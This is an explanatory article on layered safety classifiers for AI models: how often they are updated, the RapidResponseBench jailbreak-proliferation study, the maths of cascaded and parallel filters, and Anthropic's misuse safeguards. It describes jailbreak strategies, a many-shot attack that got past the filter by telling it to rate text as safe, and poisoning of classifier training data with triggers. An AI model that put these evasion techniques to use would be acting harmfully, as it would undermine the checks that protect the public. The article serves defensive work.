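# Layered safety classifiers updated at different speeds

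## How safety classifiers work and why they go out of date

A safety classifier, or guardrail, is a model that runs alongside an AI system and labels its inputs or outputs as harmful or harmless, so that the service can block the harmful ones. Companies use these classifiers because training the main model to refuse harmful requests leaves gaps. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past an AI's safeguards. New jailbreaks appear within days, while fully retraining or redesigning a classifier can take weeks or months. Many developers therefore layer their defences, combining parts that they can change in hours with parts that change slowly.

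### What a classifier does and where it sits

A guardrail has a much narrower task than a chatbot. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, defines that task as reading a piece of content and deciding whether it is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks.

Developers usually build a safety classifier from examples. In the traditional method, as OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes it, people collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts and label them according to a written policy, and the classifier learns to reproduce the labels. Because the classifier infers the boundary from the labeled examples and not from the policy's text, a developer who changes the policy must relabel the data and train again.

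A classifier normally outputs a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the service blocks an item. Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of harmful items caught, but also produces more false positives, which are harmless items blocked by mistake. False positives add up quickly because nearly all traffic is harmless. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier with 95% recall that wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests will stop 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

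A filter on requests runs before the main model starts, so a blocked request uses very little compute. It can't help when an ordinary-looking request leads to a harmful answer. Artificial Analysis gives the example of a media generator that turns a benign prompt into an inappropriate image. A filter on answers covers that case, but it has to keep up with text the user is already reading. Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, re-ran a small classifier after every sentence of an answer and cut the answer off at the first harmful one. Only a quick filter can work this way. A guardrail that writes out its reasoning would have to reason again after each sentence, and the one Na tested took about 150 times as long per verdict.

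Some filters read the whole exchange, request and answer together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses a riddle to show why this is needed. An attacker asks how to capture "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift". The answer alone looks like a fanciful passage about vapours, and a reader needs the clues in the request to recognise it as a recipe for hydrochloric acid. Paid testers found about half as many serious breaches per attempt in Anthropic's exchange classifier as in a pair of separate request and answer filters, but the ratio is rough because it is based on only 2 breaches against 13. The exchange classifier also used about 50% more computing.

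### Why a frozen filter falls behind

Developers keep the filter separate from the main model partly so that they can update it faster. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025), retraining a large language model is so slow and expensive that its built-in refusals often lag months behind the latest jailbreaks, whereas developers can retrain a small classifier far more often. But they train most guardrails once and freeze them at release, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper written partly at the Chinese security company Sangfor.

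Piet and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests dated February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and ran it unchanged on the rest. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. They then retrained the detector every week on new traffic, using its own labels. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining every week on new human labels did no better.

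These figures probably understate the problem. The collection holds only handwritten, reusable jailbreaks, much of its timeline comes from votes on a website where people shared them, and the experiment assumed that no attacker was trying to evade the detector. Piet and colleagues also expected self-labelling to fail against a wholly new technique, because a detector that mistakes the attack for harmless will then train on that mistake. For such attacks they built a separate monitor, which replaces the harmful question in a suspicious prompt with ten other questions known to be harmful and checks how often a language model answers them. The monitor was less accurate overall, but it caught some attacks that the retrained detector missed.

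How badly a frozen filter performs depends on what is new about the threat. A known threat is one the training data already cover, such as "Can you find the home address that goes with this phone number?" A threat new in form is a familiar harmful request in an unfamiliar disguise, such as "In my play, a clerk reads out the address that belongs to a phone number. Write her line." A threat new in content is a plainly worded request involving a kind of harm the filter was never trained on, such as "Which baccarat site is easiest for a beginner to join?" A bank may want its assistant to refuse that question, and Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank complaining that their filter had let gambling requests through.

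The two kinds of novelty can produce very different results in the same filter. Ming and colleagues tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B filter on both, using F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of harmful items a filter catches with the share of its flagged items that are harmful. It scored 93 on requests rewritten in classical Chinese and 21 on misinformation about territorial sovereignty. Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored below 1 on the sovereignty set, possibly less because of its age than because Meta never meant it to block such claims.

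An out-of-date filter can also block too much. Before any update, Sangfor's own filter caught 97% of the harmful requests in an unfamiliar role-play format, but it also blocked 67% of the harmless ones. On gambling, by contrast, it caught only 43% of the harmful requests.

Defenders against spam and online abuse had worked through much of this before chatbots existed. *Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes the software that then checked every action on Facebook, about 25 billion a day. It divides the contest with attackers into four repeating phases. In the attack phase, nobody has noticed anything. In the detection phase, defenders prepare a response, which includes training a model and loading it. In the defence phase the response works, and in the mutation phase the attacker looks for a way round it. The defender gains by shortening the first two phases and lengthening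 the last two. Stein and colleagues concluded that speed of response can matter more than precision and recall. They preferred a filter with 2% false positives today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, to one with 1% tomorrow, when it affects 100,000. Their staff could load new rules and models without restarting the system, and the classifiers used three sets of statistics, updated within milliseconds, within seconds and once a day. The same reasoning applies to AI services, except that damage from spam grows with the number of people it reaches, whereas a single detailed answer about a weapon may do serious harm.

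### Update time and running time

A filter's update time is the time from when someone notices a gap to when the corrected filter is in use. It includes collecting and labelling examples, training, testing and release. When Sangfor's staff did all of this by hand, each new threat took them from a few days to a couple of weeks. Developers can shorten the first steps by having a language model write many variants of an observed jailbreak as training data, a technique called jailbreak proliferation.

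Running time, the time a filter takes to judge one request or answer, is usually a fraction of a second. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, which gives its verdict directly, and 792 milliseconds for GuardReasoner, a model of similar size that first writes out its reasoning. The paper's own design reasons in internal numbers instead of written words and takes 57 milliseconds.

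A classifier that runs quickly is not necessarily quick to update. A small trained classifier runs quickly but is slow to change. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives the written policy along with each item and reasons about how the policy applies, so it is slow and fairly expensive to run, but its behaviour changes as soon as someone edits the policy. GuardReasoner is slow to run because it reasons at length, and slow to update because its standards come from training. *CoPE* (2025) is quick to run and to update, because it is about 1% the size of the largest models and applies whatever policy text it receives. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) also puts the policy in the prompt and aims for a verdict in under 100 milliseconds. However, OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and suggests training one for more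 complex risks.

The literature uses "fast layer" both for layers that run quickly and for layers that can be updated quickly. *SafeLens* (2026), a "fast-and-slow" filter for video, uses the words for running time, with a light screening module as the fast part and a reasoning model as the slow part. Stein and colleagues cared about both kinds of speed and kept most checks under 50 milliseconds, but their argument about fast response concerns updating. From here on, a fast-updating layer means the part of a defence that developers can change in hours or days, such as rules, policy text, stored examples or a quickly retrained classifier, however long it takes to judge an item. A slow-updating layer is the part that changes over weeks or months, such as a large classifier, its full training data or its architecture.

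### Cascades and parallel filters

Developers who run several filters also have to decide how to connect them. In a cascade, a filter that uses little compute checks every item and passes only suspicious ones to a filter that uses more compute, whose result is final. Parallel filters each check every item, and any one of them can block it.

For a cascade, let r1 and r2 be the recall of the cheap and the expensive filter, c1 and c2 their costs per item, and f the share of all traffic that the cheap filter passes on. Then:

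recall = r1 × r2

cost per item = c1 + f × c2

If r1 = 95%, r2 = 90%, f = 5%, c1 = 1 and c2 = 50, the cascade catches 85.5% of harmful items and uses 3.5 units of computing per item. Running the second filter on everything would catch 90% and use 50 units per item, so the cascade loses 4.5 percentage points of recall but uses 93% less computing.

Developers can recover some of the lost recall by lowering the first filter's threshold, because an item it flags wrongly gets a closer check instead of an immediate refusal. If passing on 10% of traffic raised r1 to 99%, the cascade would catch 89.1% and use 6 units of compute. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade of roughly this shape, in which the first filter used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The formula gives a total of 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units. The first filter, which checks all the traffic,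 accounts for 77% of that, which matches the share they report. They later replaced it with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already computed, which adds almost no compute.

Because the filters' catch rates multiply, updating only the second filter has a limited effect. If a new jailbreak gets past the first filter 80% of the time, the cascade catches at most 20% of such attempts, no matter how quickly developers correct the second. To catch more, developers have to update the first filter.

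Parallel filters avoid this problem because a new filter can block a new jailbreak as soon as the filter is deployed, even if the older filters miss it. If the two filters above ran in parallel and failed independently, their combined miss rate would be 5% × 10% = 0.5%. But their costs would add up to 51 per item, and filters that wrongly block 0.1% and 0.2% of harmless traffic would together block up to 0.3% of it.

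The 0.5% figure is usually too good to be true. Some harmful requests are hard for any filter to recognise, classifiers trained on similar data tend to share blind spots, and an attacker who has beaten one filter will look for wording that beats the other as well. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact expression for two filters that judge the same input. If p1 and p2 are the miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, then:

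joint miss rate = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))

With ρ = 0, this is the product of the two miss rates. With ρ = 0.3, the two filters in the example together miss about 2.5%, five times what they would miss if their errors were independent. In the worst case, every item that gets past the better filter also gets past the weaker one, so the pair misses 5% and the weaker filter adds only running costs and false positives.

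The cascade formula also assumes independence, but in a cascade the overlap helps. If both filters tend to catch the same harmful items, the expensive one misses fewer of those that the cheap one passes to it, and recall in the worked example can rise from 85.5% to as much as 90%.

How much the filters' misses overlap depends on what kinds of filters are combined. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, found that pairs of language-model judges screening AI agents' actions missed the same harmful action several times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict. The misses of a set of fixed rules and one judge were close to independent. That test did not include an attacker adapting to the filters. Cunningham and colleagues found a similar pattern on jailbreaks. Errors made by their probe and a separate classifier were closer to independent than errors made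 by two separate classifiers, even though all of them had learned from the same kind of data.

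## RapidResponseBench: blocking a class of jailbreaks after seeing one example

A developer who spots a new jailbreak can block that exact prompt within minutes, but the attacker then only has to reword it. A quick fix is much more useful if it also stops prompts that nobody has sent yet. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to state this idea in full, and it introduced a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, to measure how much a filter can learn from one or a few observed jailbreaks. Ten months earlier, Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* had sketched a similar system in a few sentences. Software would read the forums where people trade jailbreaks, test the newest ones and generate training data for the classifiers, and a person would approve each change before it went live.

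Peng and colleagues focused on responding quickly to new jailbreaks because attempts to build an unbreakable defence had gone badly. People had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release, and ten years of work on similar attacks against image-recognition systems had brought little progress. A developer who expects every filter to fail eventually can still try to keep each failure short. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences, so the premise still holds.

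The experiment used GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, which are several generations behind current models, so we shouldn't expect the same success rates on a service running today. The method has spread anyway. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) cites the paper as an important reason to think that the company can patch jailbreaks quickly. OpenAI has built what it calls a rapid response loop for the agent in its Atlas browser to counter prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. OpenAI doesn't expect that problem ever to be completely solved, Fortune (2025) reported.

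### How the benchmark works

Peng and colleagues placed the same filter, Meta's Llama Guard 2, in front of each of the three models. It reads only the user's prompt, so it adds little delay and the model can stream its answer as usual. They attacked each guarded model with six published strategies: PAIR, ReNeLLM, Skeleton Key, many-shot jailbreaking, Crescendo and Cipher. Some hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking task or an encoding. Skeleton Key tries to persuade the model to change its rules, and Crescendo builds up to the harmful request over several turns.

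RapidResponseBench also includes a variant of each strategy that the defender never sees before the test. The variant might use a different encoding or add a second trick. It simulates an attacker who adjusts a method after the defender has blocked it.

The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a standard list. The researchers used 100 to produce jailbreaks that the defender could learn from, another 100 to test the same strategies, and a further 100 to test the variants. No request appears in two sets, so a filter can't do well by memorising topics. The defender sees 1 to 25 successful jailbreaks per strategy and updates the filter. A separate language model then judges whether each new attempt got a harmful answer, which gives the attack success rate. To see how the update affects ordinary users, Peng and colleagues measured refusals on WildChat, a collection of real queries to ChatGPT from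 which automatic filters had removed inappropriate content.

RapidResponseBench tests threats that are new in form, so its results don't indicate how a filter would handle threats that are new in content, such as the gambling requests that got past Sangfor's filter.

Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of a model behaving badly, initially got nothing past Llama Guard 2. The attack worked after the researchers added a line to each example telling the filter to rate the text as safe. Llama Guard 2 is a language model, and it tends to follow instructions in the text it judges. Later filters that are also language models could have the same weakness, and Peng and colleagues suggest more research on it.

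### Turning one jailbreak into a thousand

One example is very little to train on, so Peng and colleagues used it to generate many similar jailbreaks, a technique called jailbreak proliferation. They gave Llama 3.1 70B the observed jailbreak and a different harmful request. The model briefly summarized the jailbreak's strategy, then wrote a new prompt that applied it to the new request. The researchers wrote the opening words of the model's reply so that it wouldn't refuse. They repeated this 1,000 times per strategy, spread over many harmful requests, and produced about 5,000 jailbreaks for GPT-4o and about 6,000 for each of the other two models. GPT-4o had fewer because many-shot jailbreaking never worked on it.

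Some of the variants were faulty. One was meant to ask for a bomb made from household items but asked for a household device that could warn a community of an emergency. The totals come to about 1,000 variants per strategy, so the faulty ones apparently went into the training data too, labelled as jailbreaks.

Peng and colleagues then compared five ways of using the data:

- Regular expressions are text patterns that a computer can search for. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a pattern for each jailbreak and had up to five tries to get it right, with feedback whenever the pattern missed its target or matched a harmless prompt. The service blocks any prompt that matches any pattern.
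- Fine-tuning means training Llama Guard 2 further, here on the jailbreaks and an equal number of harmless queries.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. A simple statistical model learns to tell the embeddings of jailbreaks from those of harmless queries.
- With retrieved examples, the system looks up the five stored jailbreaks most similar to an incoming prompt and shows them to the guard as it makes its decision.
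- A protective suffix is a short reminder, also by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that the system adds to the end of the user's prompt to steer the main model away from the jailbreak. The guard itself doesn't change.

A guard fine-tuned on jailbreaks might flag more of everything, which would make it look better at catching attacks while it also blocked more harmless queries. Peng and colleagues therefore reset its threshold after training so that the system refused the same share of queries as before.

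Peng and colleagues use "rapid response" to mean noticing a new jailbreak quickly and adapting the system soon afterwards. They measured how few examples a filter needs and reported no update times, but the recipes allow rough estimates. Retrieved examples need no training, so a developer can add one as soon as somebody has checked it. Later systems such as *GuardrailAgent* (2026) refresh their stored examples automatically, for instance every week or month. The statistical model on embeddings should take seconds to fit. Fine-tuning made one pass through 10,000 to 12,000 texts and adjusted only a small set of extra weights attached to the guard. That probably takes a few hours at most on a modern chip. By these estimates, all five recipes count as fast-updating layers, and a developer can choose among them mainly by how well they work.

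### What one example buys

Fine-tuning worked best. After the guard had seen one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new requests that used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 on the unseen variants. With those reductions, a jailbreak that had worked half the time would work about 0.2% of the time in its original form and about 3% of the time as a variant.

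The remaining 3% success rate is a bigger problem than it looks, because attackers can try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who sent 50 different prompts would have about an 80% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, compared with about 10% at a success rate of 0.2%. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a guard that blocks one version of a request will tend to block the next, but the difference between the two rates still matters a good deal against a persistent attacker.

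Fine-tuning also raised refusals on harmless queries the least of the five methods. Peng and colleagues took this to mean that the guard had learned to recognise jailbreaks better and hadn't just become stricter. They added that Llama Guard 2 had probably never trained on WildChat, so some of the benefit may come from becoming familiar with WildChat-style queries. A service that already trains its filter on its own traffic might see refusals on harmless queries rise more.

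Regular expressions came second on the known strategies, cutting attack success more than 15-fold after one example of each. They lost much of that advantage on the variants because they match particular wording, which several of the variants translate, misspell or encode differently. The classifier on embeddings also did much worse on the variants, while the guard with retrieved examples held up better. The protective suffix sometimes did better on the variants than on the original strategies. Regular expressions still make sense as a stopgap while a fine-tuned guard goes through testing, provided the developer expects attackers to get round them soon.

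Proliferation accounts for much of fine-tuning's lead. Averaged over the known strategies and the variants, attacks on the fine-tuned guard succeeded 12% of the time without proliferation and about 1.3% of the time with the full 1,000 proliferation attempts per strategy. In the comparison without proliferation, Peng and colleagues repeated the single observed jailbreak until the training set was the same size, so the improvement came from variety, not the amount of text. Proliferation roughly halved attack success for regular expressions and embeddings. The protective suffix did better than either fine-tuning or regular expressions without proliferation, but proliferation barely helped it.

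The quality of the model that writes the variants mattered less than the number of variants. Peng and colleagues tried models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters. Using the strongest instead of the weakest cut the attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the improvement was not steady across the models in between. The other methods gained little from a better model. A developer can therefore get most of the benefit without a leading model, though that could change with jailbreaks that are harder to imitate. At least one encoded prompt written by Llama 3.1 70B asked a vague question about secure access to a network instead of the intended request for a guide to hacking one.

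The benchmark is easier than real use in at least two ways. The defender learns all six strategies at once, whereas a real service meets them one after another and has to retrain without forgetting earlier ones. Ming and colleagues later followed one filter through six successive updates. The benchmark's attackers also don't adapt to the defence, because the variants were prepared in advance and nobody searched the updated guard for weak spots. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the response works may be able to design attacks around it.

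### When a fast fix is fast enough

Peng and colleagues say that the method's ability to prevent serious misuse depends on whether developers notice jailbreaks and release fixes early, and on whether the harm takes many exchanges with the model. Their experiment tests none of these conditions, but other work is relevant to each.

A service has to notice a jailbreak before it can block similar ones, and RapidResponseBench takes this step for granted. Peng and colleagues assumed that a service can recognise a successful jailbreak after the answer has gone out, when there is time for a slower, more careful check. They suggested paying outsiders to report jailbreaks, and hoped that most people who discover one mean well and use much the same strategies as malicious users.

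Piet and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to notice a new jailbreak. They tested their weekly retrained detector on two families of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data. Among the prompts that got harmful answers, the detector caught 10% in one family and 14% in the other. Their separate monitor, which tests whether a suspicious prompt also unlocks answers to other harmful questions, caught 51% and 79%. A developer who relies on the filter to find new jailbreaks will therefore miss most attacks of a really new type, and would do better to check how the main model responds. Piet and colleagues point out that the monitor doesn't have to catch a jailbreak the first time, because a popular one will soon turn up again. But it has few chances to catch one that its finder keeps private and uses only rarely.

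Once someone has noticed a jailbreak, training a new classifier probably takes less time than testing and releasing it. Peng and colleagues say companies need clear procedures and automated pipelines, among other things. Anthropic said in 2025 that it aims to reinforce its classifiers within days to weeks, depending partly on how serious the threat is.

Skipping the checks is risky because attackers write some of the training data. *Rapid Poison*, a later paper about this method, describes how an attacker can hide instructions in a jailbreak for the model that writes the variants. When 1% of the data were poisoned, attackers could make the classifier block harmless prompts that had a feature of their choosing, such as a keyword, or let jailbreaks through whenever a chosen trigger was present. At that rate, a person who reads 50 randomly chosen training examples has only about a 40% chance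 of seeing a poisoned one. In its original sketch, Redwood Research asked for human approval and protection against poisoning, both of which add to the update time.

The condition about many exchanges matters most. A failure is low-stakes if no single harmful answer does much damage, so the developer has time to notice a pattern and correct it. Spam and much ordinary abuse of chatbots are like this. A failure is high-stakes if one answer, or a handful, can do a lot of damage.

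A simple calculation shows how the number of exchanges interacts with speed. Suppose an attacker needs N harmful answers and can make use of q of them a day. If the developer takes d days to notice the jailbreak and u days to fix it, the fix arrives in time when:

d + u < N / q

An attacker who needs 300 answers and can use 20 a day needs 15 days. If the developer notices the jailbreak after 3 days and releases a fix 5 days later, the attacker has 160 answers and has to find a new jailbreak to get the rest. But if the attacker can send all 300 questions from a script in one afternoon, no realistic update will come in time. Fast updates help only if something other than the number of questions slows the project, for example if each question depends on the result of a laboratory step. Peng and colleagues make the same point when they ask whether misuse requires sustained, serial interaction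 with the jailbroken model.

An attack that takes many exchanges also gives the developer more chances to notice it. Redwood Research considered an attacker who needs 100 answers and a monitoring system that catches each harmful query with a probability of only 5%, while flagging 0.1% of all queries for a person to check. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. With 30 queries it would be about 79%, and with one query 5%. The calculation assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught, which favors the defender, because an attacker who finds wording that the monitor misses will keep using it. Peng and colleagues add that people may first try out a jailbreak on something minor, such as getting the model to swear, which could warn the developer before they use it for anything dangerous.

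Redwood Research assumed that serious harm from biological weapons would take at least hundreds of answers, and possibly thousands, because it thought a model would help mainly by giving the equivalent of many hours of expert advice. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of the essay, said he was no biosecurity expert. In a footnote he considered whether 1 to 30 very good answers might be enough. He doubted it, but thought the disagreement might depend on this point. Anthropic consulted people with long experience in biosecurity, who thought that most of the ways a model could contribute involve long processes and repeated interactions. The company designed its 2025 protections around that judgement, and said it would keep reviewing how long someone would need access to a model to get real help. The judgement is expert opinion, and nobody can safely test it by experiment.

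Cybercrime looked like the easier case in 2024. Redwood Research reasoned that models not far better than human hackers could help criminals only by making their labour cheaper, so a company might keep the damage below $100 million if it let through fewer than about 100,000 harmful queries. That reasoning is weaker now that leading models can find software flaws that experts miss. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The company can raise a jailbreak's rating because of a single output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) also found, using a set of 28 jailbreaks, that developers can't count on a jailbreak to make the model less useful.

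For harms of this kind, a fast fix protects only against later attackers, because the first one already has the answer. Whether the first attacker succeeds depends on how well the filter worked before anyone had seen the jailbreak, which is mostly determined by the slow-updating layer. Proliferation can also help if the developer's own testers find the jailbreak first, but then the testers' speed matters rather than the speed of the response to attacks.

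When a developer can't find a fix, it can still restrict access to the model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a simulation in which novices start trying to misuse an assistant at different times, and a universal jailbreak defeats every safeguard at a chosen point. With the example settings, the developer can cut off access quickly enough to keep the risk low, even if it never blocks the attack. This fallback works only when the harm is slow to develop, because cutting off access doesn't remove what users have already learned.

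## Anthropic's safeguards: classifiers retrained in hours, systems redesigned over months

Anthropic began using jailbreak proliferation in its defences in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with new protections against misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to need them, though it hadn't established that it was. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) explains how the protections fit together and how long they take to update, which Peng and colleagues didn't measure.

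Anthropic designed the protections only to keep people with a basic scientific education from getting sustained help with such a weapon. It expected that help to take dozens of questions over weeks or months, so a person would need a universal jailbreak, one that works on most questions in a harmful field. The company therefore concentrated on making universal jailbreaks rare. It did not try to hide single facts that are easy to find elsewhere, such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first Anthropic trained the classifiers only on biological weapons.

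### What each layer does

The first layer is Claude's training to refuse harmful requests. Real-time classifiers then check requests and answers, and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic uses three further layers to detect when someone has got past the classifiers.

Offline classifiers review conversations afterwards, when nobody is waiting for a reply, so they can be larger and more accurate. A bug bounty programme pays outside testers who report universal jailbreaks. In 2025 the rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, and Anthropic calculated that a skilled tester who needed 50 hours to find a very good one would earn $520 an hour. Threat intelligence contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and leaked access keys. All three are meant to reduce d, the number of days before the developer notices a jailbreak, in the condition d + u < N / q.

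The classifiers also block some legitimate biology work, so Anthropic exempts certain customers after checking the organisation and its security. A key stolen from one of these customers would get an attacker past every classifier, so the contractors specifically look for such keys. By February 2026 the exemptions covered a few hundred people, US government users with security clearances, and up to 10,000 people at one large life sciences company.

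According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the top reward had risen to $45,000 by then, and more than 100 testers were taking part each month. But the company had made offline monitoring a lower priority because it hadn't found the results "actionable enough". Offline monitoring was the layer best placed to catch a jailbreak that its finder uses but never reports, and threat intelligence can only partly replace it. The contractors had found no universal jailbreaks in private forums, but Anthropic said it was hard to tell whether none existed or the contractors had failed to get into the right places.

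### From a written list to a trained classifier

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because their training data come from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden content. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The paper's example constitution for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals, purifying them and scaling up their production. It allows lists of common medicines, explanations of household chemicals and high-school chemistry. The allowed entries are meant to keep the classifier from flagging chemistry in general. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic added a middle category for uses that are relevant to weapons but might be legitimate.

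To turn the list into training data, Sharma and colleagues gave it to a language model that had not been trained to refuse. The model wrote questions covering every category, then harmful and harmless answers to each. Another model removed any refusals. Software then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. Separately, a model read descriptions of known jailbreak techniques and wrote new attacks, including long ones spread over several turns. Sharma and colleagues added a large set of harmless texts from contractors rather than users' conversations, and trained a version of Claude on the whole collection.

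The labels come from the categories, so nobody has to relabel thousands of texts when a rule changes. Proliferation works similarly but starts from an observed attack. Anthropic can therefore respond to a new form of attack by generating variants of it, and to a new kind of harmful content by adding an entry to the constitution and generating examples.

The classifier that checks answers has a harder job than the one that checks requests, because it has to judge unfinished text. After every token, a word or piece of a word, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the service stops the answer if the estimate crosses a threshold. For an answer of T tokens with the label y (1 if harmful, 0 if harmless), training minimises:

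loss = λ × (error in predicting the next token) + Σ error(y, p_t), summed over t = 1 to T

Here p_t is the estimate after t tokens, and λ sets how much weight goes to ordinary next-token prediction, which keeps the training stable. Once the service has stopped an answer it can't take the decision back, so the score that matters in use is the highest one so far. Training on that score from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token then affects what the model learns. Sharma and colleagues therefore blended two versions of the estimate, where s_t is the classifier's raw score at token t:

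p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s_1, …, s_t)

They raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, so the classifier first learned from every token and later trained on the task it would perform in use.

In more than 3,000 hours of red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, nobody found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product. For the next version, Anthropic wrote a much longer list of allowed content and trained smaller classifiers on more varied data. That version let through fewer than 5% of a set of automated jailbreaks, compared with 86% for Claude without the classifiers. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

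Anthropic then opened a demonstration version to the public and asked people to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Anthropic estimated that each of the four needed at least 33 hours and that they averaged 50. Even after answering seven questions, people spent at least three more hours on the eighth. Anthropic therefore had to plan for a determined expert finding a universal jailbreak in about a week of full-time work.

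### Two tiers of response

Anthropic's plan for responding to jailbreaks has two tiers. In the rapid tier, staff adjust the classifiers without major changes to how the system works, often within 1 to 10 days. The long-term tier is for attacks that expose a fundamental weakness, and involves developing new defence techniques or a new architecture over weeks to months. Anthropic chooses its response and timing based on whether the jailbreak is public, how many questions it works on, how much of the model's ability it preserves, what each fix would take, and how much the fix would annoy legitimate users.

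To test the rapid tier, Anthropic split about 16,000 prompts from Sharma and colleagues' red-teaming by date into an earlier and a later half. It generated variants of the attacks in the earlier half, trained a new classifier on them and tried it on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%.

Dividing the prompts by date makes the test more realistic than a random split would, because it tests the classifier only on later attacks. The 20-fold reduction is close to the 15-fold reduction that Peng and colleagues measured on unseen variants, and far from the 240-fold reduction on strategies the guard had already seen. The test is still easier than real use, because the later attacks came from the same programme. Many probably came from the same people working on the same ten questions, and none of them had a chance to study the updated classifier for weak spots.

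The update also made the classifier block more of the harmless biology questions in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%, and five increases of that size would double the original rate. Anthropic thought it could probably prevent much of this by generating more examples of harmless advanced biology, which would mean another round of data generation and testing. Peng and colleagues had reset their guard's threshold after training to keep the refusal rate constant. Anthropic doesn't mention doing this, so some of the fall in successful attacks may come from a generally stricter filter.

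Training the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took 1 to 2 hours. Release could add more time, sometimes days. Training and evaluation together take under three hours, about 1% of a ten-day response, so a faster training method would barely shorten it. Anthropic doesn't break down the remaining time, but it has described some of the work around a release. Customers can use Claude through Anthropic, Amazon's cloud or Google's cloud, and Anthropic regularly sends identical test prompts to all three to check that they block the same content. Before releasing a significant change to the classifiers, it also runs a dedicated bug bounty on the new version.

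### One day in five to ten

Based on its view of attackers and of updates to its defences, Anthropic expected a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak to be available on one day in every five to ten, or less often. A jailbreak is "publicly known" if someone could find it with an ordinary internet search, and "highly effective" if the model can still give detailed, accurate help while jailbroken.

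Anthropic gives no calculation behind the estimate, but a simple one shows what it requires. If public jailbreaks don't overlap, then:

share of days with a working jailbreak = days until the fix / days between one public jailbreak and the next

If a fix takes 5 days after a jailbreak becomes public, new jailbreaks can appear at most once every 25 to 50 days, and if it takes 10 days, at most once every 50 to 100 days.

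The estimate therefore depends on rare jailbreaks as well as quick fixes. Anthropic gave several reasons to expect both. Red-teaming had shown that universal jailbreaks are hard to find. Few people have a reason to look for one, because the classifiers cover a narrow subject and legitimate users can apply for an exemption. The bug bounty and the contractors should reveal new jailbreaks, and the 11% to 0.53% result suggested that staff could then fix them quickly. Anthropic also expected the system to get stronger, since training against one kind of attack had helped against others.

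Anthropic also assumed that a jailbreak usually makes the model less useful, and ran a trial to check. Twenty-four people with science backgrounds but no experience in biology spent up to 16 hours planning how to obtain an infectious virus. One group had only internet search, another had a Claude model without safeguards, and a third had the protected model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. People with the jailbreak did about as well as those with internet search, while those with the unprotected model did significantly better. With only eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Anthropic warned against assuming the same of all jailbreaks, and the later finding that 28 jailbreaks didn't reliably make models less useful gives more reason for caution.

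The most doubtful assumption is that an attacker needs access over a long period. Someone with a two-month project would have a working jailbreak on 6 to 12 of those days, or fewer, but could easily ask dozens of questions in a single day. Anthropic acknowledged that a person might draw up a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. It thought this less likely than sustained use and left it out of the main analysis, but said it was less confident in its protections against this kind of misuse.

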